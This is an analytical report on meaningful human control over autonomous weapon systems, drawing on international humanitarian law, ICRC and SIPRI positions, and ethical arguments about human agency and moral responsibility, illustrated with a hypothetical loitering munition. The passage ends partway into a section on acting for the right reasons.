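# Meaningful human control as an ethical requirement: human agency and moral responsibility in decisions to use force

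## What the law already asks of the person who uses a weapon

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of force, especially for weapons that find and strike targets on their own. It requires a person to keep a certain type and degree of control over an attack, though which type and how much are disputed. Governments, the Red Cross, campaigners and philosophers have debated the standard since 2013, on both legal and ethical grounds. The law of war, formally called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to foresee and limit the effects of what they do, and nobody can limit the effects of a weapon they no longer control. The ethical argument also requires a person to decide on the attack and be able to answer for it, even when the attack breaks no law. How much this adds depends on how much the law already requires.

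### Weapons that select and attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Specialists call selecting and attacking the "critical functions". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how these weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or weight. If the reading matches a stored technical description, called a target profile, the weapon strikes.

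A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because its target profile is just a certain weight or contact. So do the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, some loitering munitions (small aircraft with a warhead that circle until they find something to hit), and the systems on some tanks that intercept incoming rockets. The definition excludes a drone that steers itself but waits for a pilot to choose the target, a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked, and software that recommends targets to staff officers. Diplomats often add the word "lethal", but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, drop it because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. They also note that states had no agreed definition at that time.

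The legally important feature of an autonomous weapon is that its user, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with it, does not know at activation which object will trigger the strike, when, or where. The user chooses a target profile, an area and a length of time. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this ignorance as the core problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. A pilot who fires a guided missile, by contrast, chooses a particular tank at a particular place and time. Smoke or bad intelligence can make the pilot wrong about that target, but the pilot still picked it.

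In a hypothetical case not based on any particular weapon, a commander releases a loitering munition over a 5-by-5-kilometre area. For 20 minutes it attacks any vehicle that matches its armoured-vehicle profile. The commander expects enemy armour in the area but does not know how many vehicles will come, or by which road. One variant of the munition searches for 48 hours, and another uses a profile of people instead of vehicles.

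Even the 20-minute version would fall outside most present practice. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching in real time and able to step in. Many of these weapons are fixed in place. Mines are the main exception to this pattern of supervised use away from civilians, and the harm they did led states to restrict them and then negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. Experience with a ship's missile defence is therefore weak evidence about a munition that roams over roads civilians use.

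### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front qualifies by its use, and only while it is used that way. The ban on indiscriminate attacks follows from the rule of distinction and covers attacks that are not directed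 at a specific military objective, as well as weapons whose effects the user cannot limit. The ICRC gives the example of a user who activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule would not prevent an attack on a tank alone on an empty road, but it may forbid attacking the same tank beside a full apartment block.

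Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with distinction and proportionality. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An operator who is steering a missile towards a tank and sees a bus stop next to it may have to steer the missile away.

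Proportionality in particular depends on what the attacker expects at launch. A commander breaks the rule by launching an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage; a bad outcome alone is not a breach. A commander with no real basis for estimating the harm or the advantage therefore has a legal problem before the strike lands. This makes a user's ignorance of a weapon's likely effects at activation a legal matter as well as an engineering one.

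It also matters when an attack begins, because most of these rules apply to "attacks", which the treaty defines only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". On one view, an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when the weapon detects or selects a particular target. The ICRC and the joint report of 2020 place the start at activation. In a 2019 paper quoted by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the United States said that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

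The ICRC's first argument for treating activation as the start of the attack is that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, because afterwards the weapon operates without human involvement. The argument is sound if humans must make those assessments, but the two readings of the law described below disagree about that. Two other arguments do not depend on this premise. When the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War surveyed its members about mines in 1982, their general feeling was that an attack exists as soon as a mine directly endangers a person. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon endangers everything in its search area that fits the target profile as soon as it is activated. A later treaty on mines also applies its ban on indiscriminate use to the placement of a mine, which is the closest equivalent to activating an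 autonomous weapon. The analogy is weaker for a munition that someone activates far away and that starts searching only on arrival.

If the attack starts at activation, the commander in the invented case has to vouch that every possible strike, anywhere in the 25 square kilometres and at any point in the 20 minutes, would be lawful, allowing for changes the commander could reasonably foresee. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time, so traffic that was well outside the square at release can be in the middle of it before the search ends. Some of that traffic might match the profile without being a lawful target, such as an armoured ambulance built on the hull of a troop carrier. Still, a commander with good reconnaissance of open country might honestly vouch for 20 minutes. The 48-hour variant runs 144 times as long, through two nights, and the commander would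 have to vouch for all the traffic on the roads in that time.

Treating the 48 hours as a series of attacks, each with its own assessment, does not ease the burden unless a human supervises the munition, because otherwise nobody is there to make the later assessments.

### Numbers, context and predictability

The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues sorts the legal trouble with autonomous weapons into three linked difficulties.

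They call the first one the "numbers" challenge. An autonomous weapon acts on technical indicators, while the rules require value judgements. This gap is clearest in proportionality, because there is no common unit for comparing the enemy's loss of a tank with injuries to bus passengers, and no numerical threshold for "excessive". Officers learn to make such judgements in training and make them in a particular situation. Statistics can help them, for instance by estimating how many people a blast would hurt, but many experts agree that such an estimate informs the proportionality assessment and cannot replace it. In the invented case, the commander can weigh the value of destroying a typical tank against a typical risk to bystanders, but the munition will hit one actual tank in surroundings that nobody assessed.

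The second difficulty is that a target's legal status can change with context. A house stops being a military objective when the enemy soldiers leave it, and a bridge may be one only while a column is about to cross. The programmers fix the profile before the attack and the user relies on planning assumptions made at activation, so the attack stays lawful only as long as those assumptions hold. The armoured-vehicle profile is a fairly easy case because a tank will still be a tank 20 minutes later, though its surroundings may have changed.

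To limit a weapon's effects, a user must also be able to foresee them, which is hard even when the weapon follows fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y". The user may know exactly how the munition will respond to a matching shape but not what the result will be, because that depends on who is nearby. Weather can change what the sensors detect, and an enemy can feed them false signals. Software that keeps learning after activation is even harder to predict because its behaviour can change in ways the user never saw; the report repeats the description "unpredictable by design". The ICRC concludes that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and that weapons that keep learning in this way are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

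Limiting a weapon's area and time of operation does not address all three problems equally. It reduces both the changes in context and the range of possible effects, but no time limit makes "excessive" something that can be calculated. A short search only helps keep the commander's own judgement current enough to cover the strike, provided the commander made that judgement in the first place.

### Could better technology remove the difficulties?

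The experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC brought together in Stockholm in June 2019 split into two broad schools on this question. The papers that states submitted to the United Nations talks the following year show much the same split.

The first school sees the difficulties as technical. Engineers could translate the legal tests into features that sensors can detect to separate military from civilian objects, specify when the weapon must hold fire, and build in self-destruct and fail-safe mechanisms as precautions. The more capable the weapon, the less its user would have to do during the attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac place the United States and Russia close to this position. It rests on the view that the law regulates effects, so any mix of humans and machines is acceptable as long as the results are not unlawful. Its appeal is that the law exists to spare people, and if a machine misidentified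 targets less often than a frightened gunner does, insisting on the gunner would lead to more deaths. Russia has similarly argued that such weapons remove errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

The second school holds that the law requires human judgement as such, however good the machine. Switzerland, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico have argued along these lines. They need not reject autonomous weapons altogether. Their point is that the user must limit the weapon so tightly that the user's own assessment still covers each strike. The textual support is that the treaty addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and people plan and decide. (Some add the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision on humanity and public conscience.)

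The treaty's wording does not fully support the second school, though, because it settles who bears the duty but does not obviously settle which tools that person may rely on. Commanders have long relied on radar and computers. Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom have taken positions between the two schools, under which humans alone carry the legal duties but may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where that reduces unlawful harm. The second school can reply that radar informs a judgement which a person then makes, whereas a target profile replaces a judgement at the moment of the strike. That difference is real, but the treaty text leaves open whether it matters legally.

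A thought experiment brings out the crux. Suppose the invented munition made fewer mistakes than the best human crew in every setting anyone tested. The first school would see no further legal need for a human after activation. The second would say that something the law requires is still missing. The states in the UN talks adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. As Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac observe, that principle concerns responsibility and does not say how far a human may let the machine do the judging. (Whether a court could convict the commander is a separate matter.)

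The disagreement matters less in practice for existing weapons than one might expect. Both schools expect the user to foresee unlawful effects, and Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that both accept three kinds of control as a minimum. First, users can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its target types, area and duration of operation, and by having an off switch. Second, they can restrict the surroundings by choosing places without civilians or keeping civilians out. Third, a human can supervise the weapon and intervene, which Boulanin and colleagues think is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

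The 20-minute munition has a good chance of being lawful on either reading if it has a narrow target profile, is used over empty country and has an operator who can call off the attack. The 48-hour variant is hard to defend on either reading if it is left unsupervised over inhabited roads. The variant that targets people is even harder to defend, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations.

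### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data as a small technical step from existing practice, and as "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36, a British campaign group, compared the two statements in its briefing *Killer Robots* (April 2013) and objected that "human control" on its own rules out almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so in a thin sense even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control.

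This is why the group asked for "meaningful" human control over individual attacks. It named three requirements and allowed that there might be more. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has come up as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The invented commander meets the second requirement and could meet the third. The first is a problem even in the 20-minute version, because no specific object has come up as a target when the weapon is released, so the commander has no targeting reason to examine.

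Three years later, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to give the idea more content in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from two premises that they expect most people to share. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, is not exercising control in any substantial sense. Roff and Moyes deliberately left open the large space between these cases, and wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the concept together. They did propose some elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene;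 and accountability.

The existing law could also weaken without being amended. Its rules protect civilians attack by attack, but nothing fixes how large an attack may be. A companion summary, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, warns that states could interpret "attack" more and more broadly, until the human legal judgement involved is too diluted to mean anything. Under such a reading, one release of the 48-hour munition would count as a single attack, even though its strikes continue for two days.

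The vagueness was useful to diplomats. Expert talks on these weapons had run since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Definitions of the technology repeatedly risked stalling the talks or going out of date, and asking about the human's role avoided both problems. States used their own wording, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement" or "sufficient level of human involvement", but Boulanin and colleagues could still read all of it as recognition that humans must exert some form of control. A government that saw control as a stopgap for immature technology could use the same phrase as one that thought the law would always require human judgement. But agreeing on the words settled little about their content, and Roff and Moyes had expected many of the answers to be political.

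In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding protocol immediately.

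## What ethics adds: the fourth element

States still disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to judge each strike or only requires lawful results. The ethical argument for human control does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what people owe one another when they use force. One version comes from the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a two-day meeting in Geneva in August 2017 with fourteen independent experts, including Heather Roff and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The conclusions are the ICRC's, and some of the experts may disagree with them.

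Some objections to autonomous weapons depend on the current limits of the technology. For example, a sensor may confuse a tractor with a tank, but engineers may build a better one. The ICRC gives more weight to objections that would apply even if sensors were perfect, partly because it is hard to predict how the technology will develop. Its central question is whether it is ethical to hand life-and-death decisions over to computer-controlled processes, even where the law permits the result.

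### The argument in order

The argument has three premises and a conclusion, although the ICRC does not lay it out that way.

The first premise is that decisions to kill, injure and destroy are human responsibilities. By 2018, more than 30 states had raised ethical concerns at the UN talks about delegating such decisions to machines. Germany, for example, told a 2016 meeting that it would not accept a system making life-and-death decisions with no possibility of human intervention. Surveys have found similar objections. In a 2011 survey, 81% of respondents rejected autonomous weapons, while 53% rejected remote-controlled drones. Both kinds of weapon keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, so the gap must have something to do with autonomy, though some respondents doubted that the technology would work. A 2017 survey of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff provides stronger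 evidence because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was still among the main objections to autonomous weapons.

The ICRC itself warns that polls cannot answer ethical questions, so the premise has to stand as a moral claim. People who judge weapons only by results will reject it. If the hypothetical munition hits fewer bystanders than a human crew would, they will ask why it matters who decided. The ICRC replies that claims of reduced harm depend on the setting and lack evidence, while the concern about human agency applies everywhere. Good evidence of reduced harm would greatly weaken that reply. It would leave only the claim that how people reach a decision to kill matters as well as the outcome, which is the least the argument needs.

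The second premise is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, since a machine has no duties and cannot answer for anything. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre make the same point in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), arguing that a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon is still a person's crime and the weapon is the tool. Few governments dispute the premise, but it does not show that some person is responsible. It leaves open the possibility that nobody is, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The argument therefore also needs an account of what a person must do to carry the responsibility.

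That comes from the third premise, under which a person upholds moral responsibility by intending the attack and having reasons for it. Suppose the munition destroys a troop carrier at a crossroads and someone asks why. "It matched the profile" is a true answer, but it gives only the cause of the strike. A justification would explain why it was right to destroy that carrier, there and then. The ICRC holds that people establish moral responsibility by giving such justifications, and that doing so makes others feel they have received justice. Boulanin and colleagues add that the person must be able to examine and state the reasons, and that others must be able to contest them.

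A pilot who picked out the carrier can try to meet that demand. The commander who released the munition also has reasons, but they concern armoured vehicles in general. In the ICRC's view, this generality weakens moral responsibility because the user does not apply an intention to each attack. But a reason for attacking a whole class can be a good reason for attacking one member of it. If the commander knows that any armour in the square during those 20 minutes belongs to a column advancing on a town, the reason covers the carrier at the crossroads. It does not cover a carrier whose crew is trying to surrender, even though that carrier matches the profile just as well. The generality is therefore harmful to the extent that the reason may not fit what the weapon hits.

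The conclusion is a definition. For the ICRC, control over force is meaningful in the ethical sense when its kind and extent keep human agency intact and let people uphold their moral responsibility. Human agency here means that a person's own intention and judgement are at work, so that the result counts as that person's act. The ICRC thinks this requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the eventual consequences of the weapon's operation in a specific attack. The standard does not exclude autonomous weapons, but it does require limits on them. (How close the connection must be is a separate and harder question.)

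The words "in a specific attack" exclude the weak sense in which any weapon is under human control because people designed it and switched it on. The ICRC says on its blog that this is not enough. Others would also look beyond the operator. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* opens with a scenario in which a drone sends its operators a request to strike a vehicle. With three seconds left the operator is still deliberating, and with one second left the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The article argues that asking only whether the operator had control is the wrong question, because developers, designers and the planner who sent the drone there also shaped the outcome.

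That is a fair point about blame, but it does not replace the ICRC's requirement. A designer who knew nothing about that vehicle could not have had a reason to strike it at that moment. Boulanin and colleagues treat human involvement at earlier stages as necessary but no substitute for control at the point of use. They also suspect that sharing a decision among many people may further dilute moral responsibility.

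The blog version defines control as what preserves "human agency and intent," while the full report's definition also includes moral responsibility. Agency and responsibility usually go together, but not always. A commander who carelessly releases the 48-hour munition over inhabited roads may be morally responsible for a death without having intended anything about that victim, and so without having exercised agency in the specific attack. The full report's definition is better because it requires both.

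### Three constraints with two justifications

The ICRC thinks law and ethics may require some similar constraints on autonomous weapons. It lists human supervision with the power to intervene and deactivate the weapon, technical requirements for predictability and reliability, and operational limits on its use. Each constraint has a legal purpose and a separate ethical one.

Supervision matters legally because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack means little if nobody is watching. Ethically, it matters because it lets a person keep deciding after the weapon is released, and change their mind. Mines are the worst case, since a mine without a self-destruct device stays active indefinitely and the soldier who laid it has no further control over it. Real supervision needs a communication link, an understanding of what the weapon is doing, and time to act. Links are hard to maintain under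 water. In missile defence, the weapon has to react faster than a person can, so even a constant supervisor may only manage to switch it off after the first wrong strike. The ICRC does not reject such defences for that reason, but says the acceptability of the risk may depend on the weapon's reliability, task, target and surroundings.

Predictability is knowledge of how a weapon will probably function in given circumstances and what effects will probably result, while reliability is knowledge of how consistently it works as intended, without failures. Users need both to meet their legal duty to foresee and limit the effects of an attack. Both also matter ethically, because people can hardly be said to intend a result they had no way of foreseeing. If the software keeps learning after it is tested, the test results no longer describe the weapon in use. If the weapon uses that software to choose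 targets, the ICRC regards the link between human intent and outcome as effectively severed. The ICRC also concedes that no weapon is perfectly predictable, even under direct human control, and it sets no threshold for how predictable a weapon must be.

Operational limits apply to the task, the type of target, the surroundings, the duration and the area. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with a two-day loiter, and the invented munition and its 48-hour variant differ in a similar way. A cruise missile may fly for a long time, but towards a target that somebody chose. Delay weakens the connection between the user's decision and the attack when nobody has chosen the target yet, because circumstances keep changing while the user's reasons stay as they were at release. Some people therefore find autonomous weapons easier to accept in the deep sea than near a populated coast.

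### Why these constraints are not enough

Suppose the commander satisfies all of these constraints. The target profile is narrow, and engineers have tested the munition thoroughly. It will search empty desert for 20 minutes while an operator watches a video feed, ready to abort if a civilian vehicle appears. A staff lawyer has cleared the release. But the commander approves it only because planning software put it next on a list, and has no view on whether the target vehicles should be destroyed. The munition then destroys two of them and kills their crews. Although every constraint was met, nobody decided on those deaths for a reason they could give.

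The ICRC argues that a weapon could be highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human agency. Uncertainty about when and where an attack will happen can also separate a person's intent from the consequences, even when the attack is lawful. Agency and moral responsibility therefore need to be a separate element, alongside supervision, predictability and operational limits.

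This report calls human agency and moral responsibility the fourth element to organise the argument. The ICRC does not number the elements, and the count could mislead readers who took it for a checklist. An inspector can examine a weapon's test record, time limit or abort switch, but agency and responsibility concern a person's relation to the result. In the ICRC's definition, they are the purpose of control, and the constraints are the means. A commander must be able to foresee and limit what a weapon will do to exercise agency over the result, but could do both very well and still not really decide anything.

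### Same limits or stricter ones

The ICRC's text supports two readings of how this ethical standard relates to the law. It says that ethical considerations "very much parallel" the minimum level of control that the law requires. On that reading, ethics gives a second reason for limits the law already imposes. The ICRC later says that the combined ethical concerns could have the most far-reaching consequences. They might rule out autonomous weapons that target people and even restrict some that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. On that reading, some lawful attacks fail the ethical standard.

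The stricter reading fits the text better. The organisation claims only that law and ethics may demand *some* similar constraints, and it sets legality aside in its opening question. In 2018 it qualified its conclusion about weapons that target people with "perhaps", but in 2021 it called on states to prohibit them.

How much stricter the ethical standard is depends on how one understands the connection between intent and consequences. Boulanin and colleagues consider a standard that would require a human to reason affirmatively about every use of force. It would exclude almost all autonomous weapons, at least where they endanger people or their property, with a possible exception for uninhabited military targets such as incoming missiles. A looser standard, under which one decision could cover several strikes, would be close to what a cautious lawyer already asks for. They do not choose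 between the two standards. They note that making the consequences more predictable would also address some of the concerns about agency, to an extent that depends on the measures used.

Even where the legal and ethical standards set the same limits today, it matters that their reasons differ. For states that see the legal problem as a technical one, the legal reason would no longer apply once the machine was good enough, but the ethical reason would remain because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

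Failing the ethical standard does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover, but there is debate over whether this is a binding test for weapons or only moral guidance. New treaties have been a surer way to turn ethical objections into law. Moral appeals preceded the bans on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. These precedents fit only in part because, as the ICRC acknowledges, earlier campaigns objected to what a weapon did to its victims, while the objection here is also to how the attacker decides to use force.

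### Does the law already demand this?

Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem an additional standard would solve if a future weapon could meet every requirement of the law of war. This question is even harder to answer for those who think the law already requires human judgement in each attack. On their view, the commander must judge the particular situation, including the people in it, which sounds very much like the agency that ethics is supposed to add. Boulanin and colleagues come close to saying so, since they ask users to exercise judgement and intent both to comply with the law and to uphold moral responsibility.

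This reading of the law is contested, and for a government that thinks the law regulates only effects, the ethical demand is clearly additional. Even if every state accepted that the law requires human judgement, that judgement would cover only whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and what precautions are feasible. A soldier who has an enemy in his sights may lawfully shoot and may also decide not to. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a target profile removes this room for restraint or mercy beyond what the law requires, unless a supervisor has the time and the means to veto the strike. The ICRC holds that military necessity and humanity already forbid more force against a lawful target than the legitimate purpose requires. On that view, the gap between law and ethics is narrower but still exists.

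Holding someone liable is also different from upholding their moral responsibility. A state can decide that whoever activates the weapon answers for what it does, and the ICRC accepts that such a rule deals with legal responsibility to some extent. But the person held liable may still have had no reason for the particular strike.

So the redundancy objection is partly right. For the 20-minute munition over open country, a commander who takes the legal assessment seriously has probably met most of the ethical requirement. The fact that this armour is about to attack a town establishes the military advantage the law requires, and it is also a reason the commander could give to a critic. The ethical standard adds most where the legal assessment has become a formality, where the machine is accurate enough that some states see no legal need for a person, or where the weapon targets people directly.

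### How others divide up control

Other frameworks divide control differently, and some do not treat agency as a separate element. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into five facets: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, fitting the weapon to the target), context control, predictability and accountability. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the main arguments against autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to answer each one. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, they arrive at three human roles.

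| Framework | What control must include | Where agency and responsibility come in |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | An informed, conscious decision to use the weapon; enough information to ensure that the action is lawful; a tested weapon and trained operators | Informed decisions with enough information about lawfulness are supposed to secure moral responsibility |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A human who acts as a fail-safe against breaches of the law; a human whose part in the attack makes accountability possible; a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people | Split between the accountability role, which is largely about criminal law, and the moral-agent role |
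| Boulanin and colleagues | Reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in its surroundings; judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack | In the requirement of judgement and intent, which also serves the law |

The main disagreement is whether meeting the legal requirements is enough to make a person morally responsible. Horowitz and Scharre think that a person who makes a conscious decision with enough information to judge its lawfulness will be both accountable and morally responsible. The imagined commander who approves a release because it is next on the list is a problem for that view, or at least shows how much it depends on what "conscious" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say that a moral agent has to make the decision, and approving one made by another person or a program may not count.

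### Is the standard too vague to apply?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" that seems to settle questions while leaving them open. In 2018 China complained more mildly, in a statement quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, that such concepts are "rather general" and need elaboration. The ethical definition is open to the same charge, since the ICRC concedes that it has not said how close the connection between intent and consequences must be, or what form it must take.

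Philosophical refinements have not yet solved this problem. *Meaningful human control* describes an account in which a system of people and machines must respond to all the human reasons relevant in the circumstances, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of the situation and of the system's effects. The paper also acknowledges that making these ideas less vague and relating them to engineering practice is very challenging.

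A vague standard can still be useful. Officers apply the proportionality rule without a numerical threshold, but they train to do so, and there is no comparable body of practice for applying "sufficiently direct and close".

The ethical standard does give the right answer in clear cases. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, a person fires by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without understanding why. That person lacks meaningful control, whereas someone who kills an enemy soldier with a sword has it. The standard also suits old weapons better than some stricter proposals do. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. But a slinger still chooses whom to aim at and when to let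 go, so the connection between intent and result is direct.

The difficult cases lie between the button and the sword, and here one can try to write rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-level scale, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
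4. A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto.
5. Nobody is involved after activation.

The first two levels would be the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions, for example by allowing the fourth level for systems that protect occupied sites and vehicles from incoming missiles. The fifth level would never qualify for an exception. Capabilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, would be a reason for more control.

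The frameworks lead to different conclusions about the 20-minute munition. If the commander knows the area and the weapon well, it probably meets Horowitz and Scharre's standards even without an abort switch, because they regard a general power to abort as unprecedented in warfare. Boulanin and colleagues would probably want a supervisor who can intervene. The munition fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules even with a supervisor, unless states have agreed on an exception for it.

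The five-level scale is fairly precise, and a defence ministry could understand all of it and still refuse to accept the default. These differences therefore do not come only from unclear language.

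## Judging whether a person decided on this attack

The ethical standard requires a close connection between what a user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack, but the ICRC has not said how close. Comparing the invented munition with familiar weapons offers some guidance, because people already have views on whether a killing with a rifle, a shell or a mine was somebody's decision.

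### Two kinds of order

An officer who orders a crew to immediately hit the armoured vehicle at the corner of a certain street has a specific intention to attack one vehicle that the officer has picked out. A commander who activates the munition has a general intention to destroy whatever matches the profile within 25 square kilometres and 20 minutes. The ICRC draws much the same contrast, and it does not think that a more detailed profile removes the difference. "A certain type of armoured vehicle" is narrower than "an armoured vehicle", but neither phrase identifies a particular vehicle.

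A specific intention does not require much knowledge. The officer may not know who is inside the vehicle at the corner, and may even be wrong that it belongs to the enemy. But the officer can ask whether it is moving, whether the crew is climbing out, and whether anyone is standing next to it. An officer who fails to ask has decided badly, but has still decided about that vehicle. The commander cannot ask any of this when releasing the munition, because nothing has matched the profile yet.

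The test of agency concerns how a person's decision relates to what the weapon hit. After a strike on a vehicle, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had decided to attack that vehicle, or a group it belonged to, and whether their reason for doing so still applied when the weapon struck.

### Distance in time, space and understanding

Boulanin and colleagues describe autonomy as distancing the decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding.

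Distance in time is the gap between activation and the strike, which could be hours, days or months. It matters because the reasons for an attack can go out of date. Suppose the commander releases the munition at noon to stop an armoured column from reaching a bridge, and the defenders blow up the bridge at one o'clock. The 20-minute munition has stopped searching by then, but the 48-hour variant goes on attacking after the commander's reason has gone. The commander may have other reasons for wanting the column destroyed, but has not necessarily considered them.

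Distance in space means uncertainty about where in the search area the strike will happen. The square in the invented case is about the size of 3,500 football pitches. A commander who has studied one road junction closely may know nothing about a farm track four kilometres away, and the strike could happen at either.

This is different from the physical distance between the attacker and the target. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away may watch one vehicle on a screen and choose to hit it. A soldier who releases the munition from the edge of the square is much closer but knows less about what it will hit. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the moral concerns about autonomous weapons are distinct from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide. They note that critics have had difficulty explaining why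 it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. The two kinds of weapon differ at least on agency, because the drone pilot has a specific intention.

Distance in understanding is what the user does not know about what will happen. Much of it comes from the distances in time and space and generally grows with them, at a rate that depends on the weapon and the surroundings. Some of it comes from the weapon's design. The commander has a tank in mind, but the sensors register heat, outline and speed. If a large tractor gives the same readings, the munition can work exactly as designed and still hit something the commander never meant to attack. An engineer can at least tell the commander which readings count as a match if the weapon uses fixed rules, but possibly nobody can if it uses machine learning.

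According to Boulanin and colleagues, users need to know enough about a weapon to predict how it will operate, and with what consequences, in the circumstances at hand, but they do not need to know its inner workings in depth. Limiting the search to a small area and a short time does not make up for a commander's mistaken idea of what the target profile covers.

### The power to hold fire

One argument for human agency is that a person can decline to take a shot that the law permits. The ICRC makes this argument, citing the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus's book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Even a weapon that could recognise enemy combatants would attack anyone who matched its target signature, whereas a sniper might spare an enemy soldier who is carrying a wounded friend, or hold fire because everyone knows the war will end in the morning.

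One objection is that nobody can call back a bullet either, since every weapon passes a point after which its user can no longer refuse. But the sniper can refuse just before that point, with the soldier in view. The commander who refuses to release the munition is refusing to start a search, not refusing to kill a particular crew. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what a person knew at the last opportunity to hold back.

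Engineers could program the weapon with some restraints, such as not firing when it detects a white flag. Boulanin and colleagues reply that this would still remove a human's ability to adapt to the circumstances. They have a point, since a programmed exception is one more general rule, and people often show mercy for reasons nobody thought to list in advance.

The discretion that lets a soldier spare a lawful target also lets the soldier shoot an unlawful one. If soldiers shot unlawful targets far more often than they spared lawful ones, someone who cares mainly about results would prefer the machine. Leveringhaus's argument does not settle that comparison, but it explains why an attack is more fully a person's act when that person could have spared the victim and did not.

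### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that deploying an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if it could one day make moral decisions as well as a human, because it could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

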